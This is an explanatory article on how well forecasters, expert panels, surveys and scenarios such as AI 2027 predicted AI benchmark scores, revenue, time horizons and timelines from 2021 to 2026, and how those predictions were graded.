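The organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would help show whose views about the distant future to trust, the experts' or the superforecasters'. The two groups' long-run forecasts differed sharply. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median probability of human extinction by 2100 is 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. For a catastrophe of any kind, the figures are 20% and 9%.

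The resolved questions didn't settle the disagreement. The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and how worried they were about the long run were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This is weak evidence that no relationship exists, because 38 questions measure an individual's skill poorly. Suppose a quarter of the variation in people's accuracy scores reflects skill and the rest is luck. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and views about risk would then appear as about 0.15, which is easy to miss in a group of 169 people because it is only about two standard errors from zero. Even a clear correlation wouldn't necessarily show whose views about risk are more accurate, since someone can be good at forecasting next year's benchmark scores without knowing how dangerous AI will be in 2100.

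More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. This question will test views about advanced AI more directly than a reading benchmark does, though the result depends on one person's judgement.

### Do people consistently underestimate AI?

Steinhardt's second round of forecasts underestimated progress on MMLU but slightly overestimated it on MATH, where the result fell at his 41st percentile. The Metaculus crowd expected even more progress on MATH than he did. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) concludes that AI capabilities have consistently surprised experts for over a decade, and counts this round as another underestimate, which is accurate only for MMLU.

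Sarma and colleagues write that both AI experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress in Steinhardt's experiment. But the evidence about experts in the first round was informal. Nobody had collected numerical forecasts from researchers, and Steinhardt relied on his own surprise and conversations with colleagues. When experts gave formal forecasts in the persuasion tournament, they did better than the superforecasters on AI, which reversed his earlier impression. He suspects people think harder when they have to write down a number and can earn a small reward for being right.

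The four AI results in the persuasion tournament also shouldn't count as four separate surprises. As a rough measure, the experts gave each result between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI. If all four reflect a single fact, that language models improved unexpectedly fast after 2022, the evidence is closer to 3 to 1. The second figure is probably much nearer the truth, because the same advances in language models raised scores on all four tests.

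On MATH, the accuracy of forecasts depended heavily on one jump in performance. The record score rose by 2.6 in log-odds, the scale on which a logistic curve becomes a straight line, between August 2021 and June 2022, then by only 0.8 over the following year. Hypermind's original forecasts implied a rise of about 0.7 a year through to 2025. That pace was almost right for the second year, but the forecasts stayed too low because they had missed the first year's jump. Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd made their forecasts after the jump and could start from the new level, which helps explain why they did so much better.

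Some forecasts from the same years overestimated progress. Systems did worse on the altered images than the Hypermind crowd expected. A July 2021 analysis of 64 Metaculus questions about AI found weak evidence that the crowd had expected too much progress. In the persuasion tournament, the groups that underestimated AI overestimated climate technology, so their mistakes don't suggest that they underestimate change in general.

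In 2021 and 2022, forecasters underestimated how quickly language models would improve on tests of mathematics and academic knowledge, especially new tests on which the models still scored low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in a later survey about 2025 were close to the results on four of the five benchmarks it discusses. Treating the earlier underestimates as a permanent bias and raising every later forecast to match would therefore have been a mistake.

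## Survey forecasts for 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2024, many people were arguing about whether AI progress had stalled. In response, the website AI Digest ran a survey asking for forecasts of the state of AI on 31 December 2025. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people forecast scores on five benchmarks, OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were, the combined revenue of three AI companies, and public concern about technology (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*).

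### Benchmark scores at the end of 2025

Four of the five benchmarks appeared earlier: RE-Bench (AI research problems), SWE-bench Verified (software problems), Cybench (hacking exercises) and FrontierMath. The fifth, OSWorld, tests whether an AI agent can do everyday computer tasks, such as updating a spreadsheet from pictures of receipts.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
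|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecasts were much more accurate than a forecast of no change. Even on Cybench, where the median forecast did worst, it was 20 points too low, while a forecast of no change would have been 47 points too low.

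Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the organisers, looked for the cause of the Cybench miss in explanations written by a few dozen respondents. Some had judged by how hard the exercises looked instead of extrapolating from earlier scores. Others expected companies to keep quiet about high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. The survey also listed the record as 35%, because the organisers didn't know that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. If respondents had predicted the same 27-point gain from the correct figure, their median would have been 72% and the miss half as large.

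On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast of 88% was almost the same as the 87% that Pimpale and colleagues got by extrapolating trends, and both were too high. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems explained the shortfall, because earlier analyses had put the error rate at 5% to 10%. In a later audit, OpenAI found faulty tests in at least 16% of the benchmark, which makes that explanation more plausible. Faulty problems can't fully explain the shortfall, though, because the models in Epoch's own runs had together solved 87% of the problems.

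Some of the results are imprecise. The RE-Bench score comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and an untested model might have done better. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages. After publishing its analysis, Epoch corrected the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%.

More than a third of respondents also gave 80% intervals for their benchmark forecasts. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of the intervals contained the result, close to the ideal 80%. But everyone was forecasting the same five numbers, so one more surprise like Cybench, where only 70% of intervals contained the result, would have made the respondents look overconfident.

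### Before and after o3

Three weeks into the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it had scored about 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous record was 2%. According to Epoch AI, the median FrontierMath forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered after it.

Much of the accuracy of the overall median, 40%, was therefore due to luck. The median combines early forecasts of around 10% with later ones of around 50%. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that 138 people on the survey's leaderboard answered before OpenAI announced o3 and 275 answered afterwards. If the announcement had come a month later, the median would probably have been far too low.

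The MATH benchmark had followed a similar path in 2021–2023, with one large jump and then slower growth. In log-odds, the FrontierMath record rose by 2.7 with o3 and by only 0.8 over the following year. Part of the difference comes from a change of evaluator. OpenAI reported the 24% for o3 itself, while Epoch measured the 40.7%, and Epoch's highest score for o3 was 18.7%. Starting from 18.7%, the rise in 2025 was 1.1, which is still much less than the rise with o3. People who treated the jump as the start of a faster trend therefore expected too much.

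One Epoch staff member publicly made this mistake in May 2025, when he expected the score to end the year clearly above 50%. He still thinks a forecast of 75% would have been reasonable at the time. About three-quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level, so a model that could handle graduate mathematics seemed likely to solve most of them. But a problem's level turned out to be a poor guide to whether a model could solve it, partly because models can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument.

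o3 also had a reported score of 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. AI Digest (2025) did not count it as a record, because it was the best of five attempts and the question allowed only one.

### Revenue, public concern and risk ratings

Respondents underestimated revenue the most. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% intervals contained the result.

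The outdated figures in the survey again explain part of the error. The survey gave starting revenue as $4.7 billion, so the median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times. But OpenAI's share of that figure dated from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, which then grew 4.8 times in a year. Growth of 3.4 times from $6.4 billion would have given a forecast of about $22 billion. In proportional terms, the old figure accounts for about half of the error and unexpectedly fast growth for the rest.

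Epoch puts more weight on growth. Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple, which gives at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure. Epoch also considered whether people had misread the question as asking for total revenue in 2025. Of the 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue, two clearly referred to the full year, and the rest were vague. Misreading may not have mattered much, because anyone who multiplied the survey's starting figure by a growth rate would have got the same answer either way.

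Public concern about technology was lower than forecasters expected. Each month the polling company Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. The median forecaster expected 2% to name computers or advancing technology by the end of 2025, up from less than 0.5%, but about 0.6% did. Epoch suspects that many forecasters simply chose a small round number. The few who forecast more than 5% tended to expect job losses and worries about AI safety to attract far more attention.

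Epoch concludes that respondents were mostly right about benchmarks but had mixed results on effects in the wider world, perhaps because they had less good data to extrapolate from. The contrast looks weaker if the errors are measured in time. Assuming steady exponential growth in revenue during 2025 and steady gains on Cybench, revenue would have passed $16 billion and the Cybench score would have passed 62% about five months before the deadline. Revenue has no maximum and was growing fast, so the same error in timing produced a much larger error in the amount of revenue than in the Cybench score. Public concern is a different kind of miss, because it never came near the forecast.

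The remaining questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its danger ratings in four areas. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65% for model autonomy, and both happened within months. For help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the median was 30%. Epoch counts this as having happened too, because GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the old standard of giving novices meaningful help. OpenAI dropped the fourth area, persuasion, from its framework.

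The forecasters' apparent skill on these three questions depends mostly on how the weapons question is treated. If it counts as "yes", the average Brier score is 0.26, about the same as saying 50% each time. Without it, the average is 0.14. In May 2025 the organisers had said they wouldn't be able to resolve the question, because OpenAI had replaced the framework it depended on.

### Who took part, and whether timelines mattered

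The respondents volunteered, mostly after hearing about the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or posts on X. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Their results are good evidence about people who follow AI closely and expect it to advance quickly, but not about how well AI researchers or the public would have done.

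People with short timelines, who expected such machines by 2030, tended to forecast higher benchmark scores but were no more accurate. On the leaderboard's scale, where individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, they averaged −0.01 on the benchmarks and people with longer timelines averaged 0.06, a small gap that chance could easily explain.

AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose staff helped to run the survey, notes that the median respondent expected human-level machines by 2030 and was about right on benchmarks. But respondents with later dates forecast the benchmarks just as well, so the benchmark results are almost no evidence for 2030 over a later date. Epoch AI points out that two people can expect the same scores and still disagree about how well those scores measure progress towards replacing human workers.

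### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts

The AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra answered the survey a week before the o3 announcement and still finished third. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. She underestimated revenue, forecasting about $17 billion. The conventional wisdom is that people make the opposite mistakes, underestimating benchmark progress and overestimating how useful AI will be. Cotra felt she had done that in previous years, though she hadn't recorded clear predictions.

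In January 2026 she published forecasts for the end of that year. Her median for the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 169. The record was then 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so her forecast roughly extended the trend. Her median for METR's 50% time horizon was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, and she added a little in case the faster recent trend continued.

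Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra, who had joined METR by then, wrote that 24 hours was no longer a very plausible median for December. Opus 4.6 had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours. She raised her forecast to more than 100 hours but warned that METR might not be able to measure a horizon that long.

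Cotra also gave a reason why horizons might start growing faster. People can rarely divide a one-hour programming task among several workers, but they can usually divide a project lasting several months. If a year-long project is a collection of tasks that each take a few weeks, AI agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to complete it as a team. She doubts that this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project precisely enough could itself take two months.

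Other forecasters had expected less than she did in January. On 1 February, traders on Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* put the chance of a horizon above 24 hours at 34%. Traders on a smaller market, *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* (2025), had put the chance that a model released by the end of August would reach 16 hours at only about 15%. In May, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

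Cotra's January post also listed ten tasks. She gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each of five easier ones by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. She checked their progress in August in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), with help from two AI models:

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Status in August | Harder task (20%) | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
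| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding with 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a film of festival standard | Not done |
| Making games | Make a basic two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a high-quality original game | Not done |
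| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | Ambiguous |

AI systems had resolved more than a dozen open mathematical questions, but readers doubted that the systems could write up the work well enough for a top journal. Cotra judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

The number of finished tasks doesn't show this by itself. If each task had the same chance of being completed every month, her probabilities would imply about four completions by mid-August, and she counted three or four. Her estimate depends on when she expected each task to be completed. If she expected most of them late in the year, as someone might if systems improve steadily, four by August is fast. She also notes that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which are probably easier than average for AI.

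### A panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a much less self-selected group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in June 2025. *Introducing LEAP* lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 people who work on AI policy, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. The institute plans to survey them monthly until 2028.

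In the first three surveys, the institute found no clear differences between the groups of experts. When it compared pairs of groups on each question, 7.8% of the differences were statistically significant, slightly more than the 5% expected by chance. Economists were not noticeably more sceptical about AI progress than people in the industry. The public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of the forecasts.

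Few of the panel's questions have resolved, but some forecasts already look too low. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The 2026 forecast was therefore too low by at least 19 percentage points.

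The miss looks smaller when counted in problems. As one reader pointed out, the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Four earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. A model with a true success rate of 14% would have about a 5% chance of solving at least five out of 15. The question also asks for the best score by any model, and the problems change over time, so an unusually lucky combination of model and problem set can determine the answer.

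In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about METR's 80% time horizon. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

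The experts' median implied that the horizon would double about every seven months, the average rate since 2019. A doubling time of four months, which many forecasters were using by then, implied a horizon of about 6.4 hours by the end of December. The experts may have distrusted the recent trend because it was short, which is often wise, or not known about it.

Their longer forecasts look slow even by the older trend. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. If the horizon doubled every seven months from May's result, it would reach eight hours in early 2027. But most panellists had probably answered before they could see that result, and METR's 80% horizons depend heavily on which curve it fits to the data.

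### The dispute over a vote share

Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and estimated what percentage of the panel would at that point choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which became one of the panel's most quoted results. The institute first reported it as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

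Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the panel would choose whichever scenario matched best, so "rapid" could win even if much of its description was wrong. They also objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. For example, an election forecast can give a candidate 55% of the vote and a 90% chance of winning.

Suppose a panellist sees a 30% chance that AI will advance so fast that 90% of the panel chooses "rapid", and a 70% chance that only 10% do. The chance that "rapid" wins is 30%, but its average share of the votes is 34% and its most likely share is 10%. Readers can't work out the chance that "rapid" wins from the panellist's answer alone. The answer equals that probability only in special cases, such as when the panel is certain to be unanimous and the panellist gives the average share.

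The institute accepted the criticism, and its report now gives the result as a predicted share of panellists. The question has this odd form partly because no official source will ever announce which scenario best describes the world, but the institute can ask the panel in 2030 and score the predictions against the vote.

Critics also objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, including AI that could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. Panellists who expected much less could only choose "slow", so the answers can't show how many expected AI to stall.

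### How forecasts for the end of 2026 stand

In late November 2026, the following forecasts had not formally resolved:

| Measure at the end of 2026 | Forecast | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 169 (Cotra, January) | 167 in September |
| METR 50% time horizon | 24 hours (Cotra, January) | At least 16 hours in May |
| METR 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours (LEAP experts, spring) | 3.1 hours in May |
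| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | 14% (LEAP experts, late 2025) | 33%, already above the forecast |

Cotra's index forecast of 169 is likely to be close. The random-walk model from the earlier section on measured trends gives a 90% range of 168 to 173 for the end of December, so her forecast is more likely to be slightly too low than too high. But if no stronger model comes out by then, the record will stay at 167 and her forecast will be two points too high.

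Her time-horizon forecast is harder to judge because METR has changed its tasks. Press reports on METR's November update put GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a working week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, her January forecast was too low, but her revised forecast of more than 100 hours may prove too high. If it does, she may have overreacted to one strong result, as many respondents did after o3.

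Two of her other forecasts depend on figures for December itself. She expected the three companies' annualised revenue to be $110 billion, with 20th and 80th percentiles of $60 billion and $300 billion. She also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, the same figure that had been too high for 2025. She gave a 10% chance that the leading AI company could dismiss all its technical staff and still progress at least three-quarters as fast. AI Digest ran another survey for 2026, on benchmarks, revenue, AI's effect on productivity and public opinion, which it can score after the year ends.

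### Carlini's intervals

A survey can sometimes reveal overconfidence before the outcomes are known. In late 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website to give 90% intervals for 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) shows the responses to one question, about what share of human contestants the best AI system would beat in a programming competition. No possible value lies inside more than half of the intervals, so at least half of the respondents will be wrong whatever happens.

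On a single question, this could just mean that people disagreed, because even calibrated forecasters sometimes miss, and many of their misses could fall on the same question. But across a whole survey, about 90% of calibrated intervals should contain the result. Carlini reports the same overconfidence on all his questions, both among people who expect AI to transform the economy and among those who think it is a fad. Respondents could have avoided it by giving wider ranges, and on this question a range of 0% to 100% was certain to contain the result.

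The AI Digest respondents did much better, with about 77% of their 80% intervals containing the result across the seven numerical questions. They were forecasting only a year ahead and had background information on each question. Intervals were also optional, so the people who gave them may have been unusually careful. Nearly all of Carlini's questions are still unresolved, but good results on some of them would not change how poorly the intervals did on the programming question.

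### AI systems as forecasters

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The best systems combine several language models, which gather data on different parts of a question and debate the answer. Developers can also test changes to a system on past questions by limiting it to information from before the event. This doesn't work with human forecasters because they remember what happened.

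The Forecasting Research Institute found in July that the best AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its continually updated set of questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) explains that this means the two were statistically indistinguishable. That doesn't show they are equally good, because it takes many questions to detect a modest difference in skill. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had thought a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-range. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in finding such limits, but the point is fair for anyone who wants to know about AI two years ahead.

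Skill at forecasting general questions may not carry over to AI. In November 2026, Scott Alexander wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that the best human and AI forecasters had both underestimated AI progress every year. He cites their forecast that summer of only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous unsolved problems in mathematics, during 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than AI experts did.

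Alexander reports two explanations from researchers. The first is that the misses should count as one because they share a cause. If AI advanced unusually fast from 2022 to 2026, forecasts on many questions would all have been too low, and the same forecasters might do well once progress returned to normal. The second is that good forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust only slightly, which works badly in a field where progress follows a steep trend. The LEAP forecasts for METR's 80% horizon fit the second explanation fairly well, because the median matched the average pace since 2019 instead of the faster recent pace. But the median AI Digest respondent overestimated SWE-bench scores, so forecasters don't underestimate every measure of AI.

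In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test covering science in general. They collected 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026 in eight disciplines, and asked six AI models whether, how and when each would happen. GPT-5.4 picked the right method from four options 79% of the time. When the models had to say whether a described result would appear by a given date, they were right only 45% to 53% of the time, below the 57% they would have scored by always answering "no".

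On average, all six models also gave dates that were too late, by 5 to 36 months depending on the model. This could reflect a tendency to underestimate progress, but part of the error comes from how Wu and colleagues built the test. The test covers only advances made by March 2026, so it includes discoveries that came sooner than expected but leaves out those still to come. The yes-or-no questions partly avoid this problem because they include altered versions of the real results. They are also very specific. One asked about the effects of a particular kind of opioid drug in mice, and a forecaster could understand that field well and still have little idea which result would be published.

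Better general models may not solve the problem of forecasting AI. Alexander asked researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute whether a user could tell an AI forecaster to adopt the views of people who expect very rapid progress. The researchers said this doesn't work, because the system raises all its estimates about AI without working out what those views imply.

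## Graded scenarios and public predictions

Unlike forecasters in surveys and tournaments, who answer other people's questions, people who write scenarios or make predictions in interviews choose their own claims, and they often leave it unclear what would prove them wrong. *AI 2027*, which five researchers at the AI Futures Project published on 3 April 2025, is easier to grade than most because it gives numbers and dates. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over programming early in 2027 and lead to superintelligence by the end of that year. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than the best people at nearly everything.

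### The pace of progress in AI 2027

In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group compares each measure with the scenario using a "pace of progress" multiplier. A value of 1 means that reality is on schedule, and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. A simple way to calculate it is

pace = time the scenario takes to reach a level / time reality takes to reach it

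OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when AI 2027 came out and $500 billion six months later, in October 2025. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion in June 2025, after about two and a half months, so actual growth ran at about 40% of the scenario's pace. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, gave the group's own figure as 44% in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts.

Other measures gave very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. METR's 80% time horizon grew 0.66 times as fast as the curve the group had published. That curve contained an error, and the time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as the corrected version. The corrected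 curve is the better test of the group's model, but the group's public forecast was the original curve.

Overall, the group put progress in 2025 at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, with a range of 58% to 66% depending on how it averaged across categories. Across the 15 individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%. The group rejected equal weighting because seven of the predictions were about computing power, which it considers a less central measure of AI progress than capabilities. By the summer of 2026, it had raised its estimate to about 75%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives a range of 70% to 90%.

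If the pace stays constant, it also implies a date. The scenario's rapid takeoff begins around January 2027, 21 months after publication:

| Pace | Where the figure comes from | Implied start of the takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest average across categories, February 2026 | April 2028 |
| 65% | Main estimate, February 2026 | December 2027 |
| 75% | Estimate in summer 2026 | August 2027 |
| 84% | Median of individual predictions, February 2026 | May 2027 |
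| 90% | Top of the range, August 2026 | March 2027 |

The choice of weighting in February therefore moves the date by only 11 months. The assumption of a constant pace matters at least as much. When the group allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, its estimate for the whole takeoff moved from late 2027–mid-2029 to mid-2028–mid-2030.

The grades so far are also weak evidence about whether a takeoff will happen. In the comments on *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a reader who doubts the scenario wrote that his technical expectations don't differ significantly from it until the start of 2027. If believers and doubters expected much the same progress until then, accurate predictions for 2025 and 2026 can't show which of them is right.

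### Why the authors expected to be early

A pace below 1 may be consistent with what the AI 2027 team expected. Lifland has written that, at publication, the scenario was close to the timeline most of its authors considered the single most likely, but faster than their median. In a reply to *My AI predictions for 2027*, a sceptic's list of things AI still won't be able to do by the end of 2027, he put the scenario at roughly his 80th percentile for speed and agreed with most of the list as a median forecast.

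Events in a scenario tend to happen too early if its writers choose the most likely duration for every step. Suppose a story has five steps, each with a 60% chance of taking three months and a 40% chance of taking 12. Choosing the most likely duration for each step gives a total of 15 months. But the chance that all five steps go that quickly is only 8%, and the average total is 33 months. The bias arises because a delay can add much more time than a quick step can save. Lifland describes the group's method as a mixture of choosing likely events and keeping the whole story plausible, so this bias probably affects AI 2027 less than it affects the example.

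### Grading one's own predictions

The AI Futures Project has an obvious interest in a good grade, but its first assessment was fairly strict and used the lower of its two averages. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written by an outsider in October 2025, is more generous. It concludes that the scenario's August predictions came true in September, partly because it counts SWE-bench scores from runs in which a model made several attempts and picked the best, which put Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 82%. It also accepts results on a revised version of OSWorld, the test of computer tasks. Readers objected to both choices, and one calculated that even with the multiple attempts, scores had risen 33% more slowly than predicted.

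The August update is easier to criticise. The group dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 computing predictions because they were old. That is reasonable for estimating the current pace, but it removed SWE-bench, one of the clearest misses, so part of the rise from 65% comes from a change in what the group counted. But some of the rise is real. Todd notes that the scenario has the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

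By the group's own estimate, the speed-up that AI gives to AI software research was progressing at only 17% of the predicted pace. The group played this number down, but a blogger at Second Thoughts considers it the most important part of the forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replied that the group had lowered its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025, before the scenario began. He thinks AI's contribution has since grown about as quickly as expected, but from a lower level.

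The group's estimate for late 2025 is similar to what it had originally assumed for the start of the scenario, a lag of about nine months. Such a lag would delay later milestones by the same amount, while a constant pace of 17% would delay the takeoff by more than eight years. Kokotajlo's explanation is plausible, but nobody can measure the speed-up directly, so the lower starting level and the similar growth rate are both the group's judgements.

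Predictions about politics did worse. AI Futures Project calls public awareness of AI its biggest error. The survey it had chosen to measure this showed no increase, though the group now doubts that the survey was a good choice. The scenario has the Chinese government consolidating the country's AI projects in mid-2026, and the group has seen no sign of this. The scenario also gave OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, but the real gap between the top American companies at the end of 2025 was closer to zero to two months. Its claim that China's best models would be six months behind held up well, as they were about seven months behind.

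Some predictions can't be graded. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can check a claim that a model is "aligned" (reliably has the goals its developers intended) until something goes wrong.

Self-grading is just as awkward for short yearly predictions. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) grades the annual report's ten forecasts from 2025 as two hits, five partial hits and three misses, and tells readers to treat the partial hits with suspicion. The success rate is 20% if partial hits count as misses and 70% if they count as hits. Even a full hit can be debatable. The report had predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the American-led frontier on a major leaderboard, and it claimed a hit because Kimi K3 came first in July 2026 on a leaderboard for web development alone.

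In November 2026, the AI Futures Project revised its timelines again after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi disagrees with the project about 2027, putting the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research that year at somewhat under 50%. He also suggests that METR's findings should not have surprised people, given what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their internal progress. He thinks people should have made many of these revisions months earlier.

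### Two earlier visions of the late 2020s

Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. The AI 2027 website credits it with anticipating models that reason step by step, more computing power at run time, training runs costing $100 million, and American restrictions on chip exports. The list is impressive, but Kokotajlo and his colleagues chose it themselves and included only successes.

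Kokotajlo's forecast missed in both directions. He expected AI to match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but Meta's Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. He has also acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared. The technical predictions did well for a forecast made four or five years ahead, and the weakest prediction was about how AI would affect people.

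Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published his essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expected the US government to take over its development. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of his predictions, rating three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge. Its author discloses that he runs a website that tracks such predictions and that he used Anthropic's Claude for much of the research.

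The essay's compute forecast shows how a trend can be clear while its next step is uncertain. Aschenbrenner expected training compute and better algorithms each to contribute about half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year, so that "effective compute" would grow tenfold annually. The scorecard cites a 2025 audit by Nathan Delisle that found this pace roughly right, with individual models up to half an order of magnitude above or below the trend. A model could therefore be about six months ahead or behind. That error is small over five years but large for someone forecasting next spring's model.

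Aschenbrenner's miss was his prediction that open models would fade as American companies kept their best methods secret. The scorecard puts the leading open models three to six months behind the frontier, at much lower prices. One reader argued that "wrong" was too harsh because the best systems are still proprietary. The scorecard's author replied that the prediction had been about open models fading, which they clearly hadn't done. Few scorecards state in advance what would change a verdict, but he promised to change this grade if the gap exceeds about 18 months for two generations of models in a row.

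Such a grade can go out of date quickly, as the one for revenue did. The scorecard put revenue well behind Aschenbrenner's sketch of $100 billion a year, because the most generous estimate in March 2026 was about $60 billion. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion by July.

### Todd's comparison of forecasters

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with forecasts by superforecasters, the public, AI experts, company leaders and himself. He found that superforecasters and the public had been furthest too slow, while AI experts did better but were still too slow. Company leaders were mostly too fast, but only slightly. Much of his evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which he joined in August 2025:

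| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
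| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

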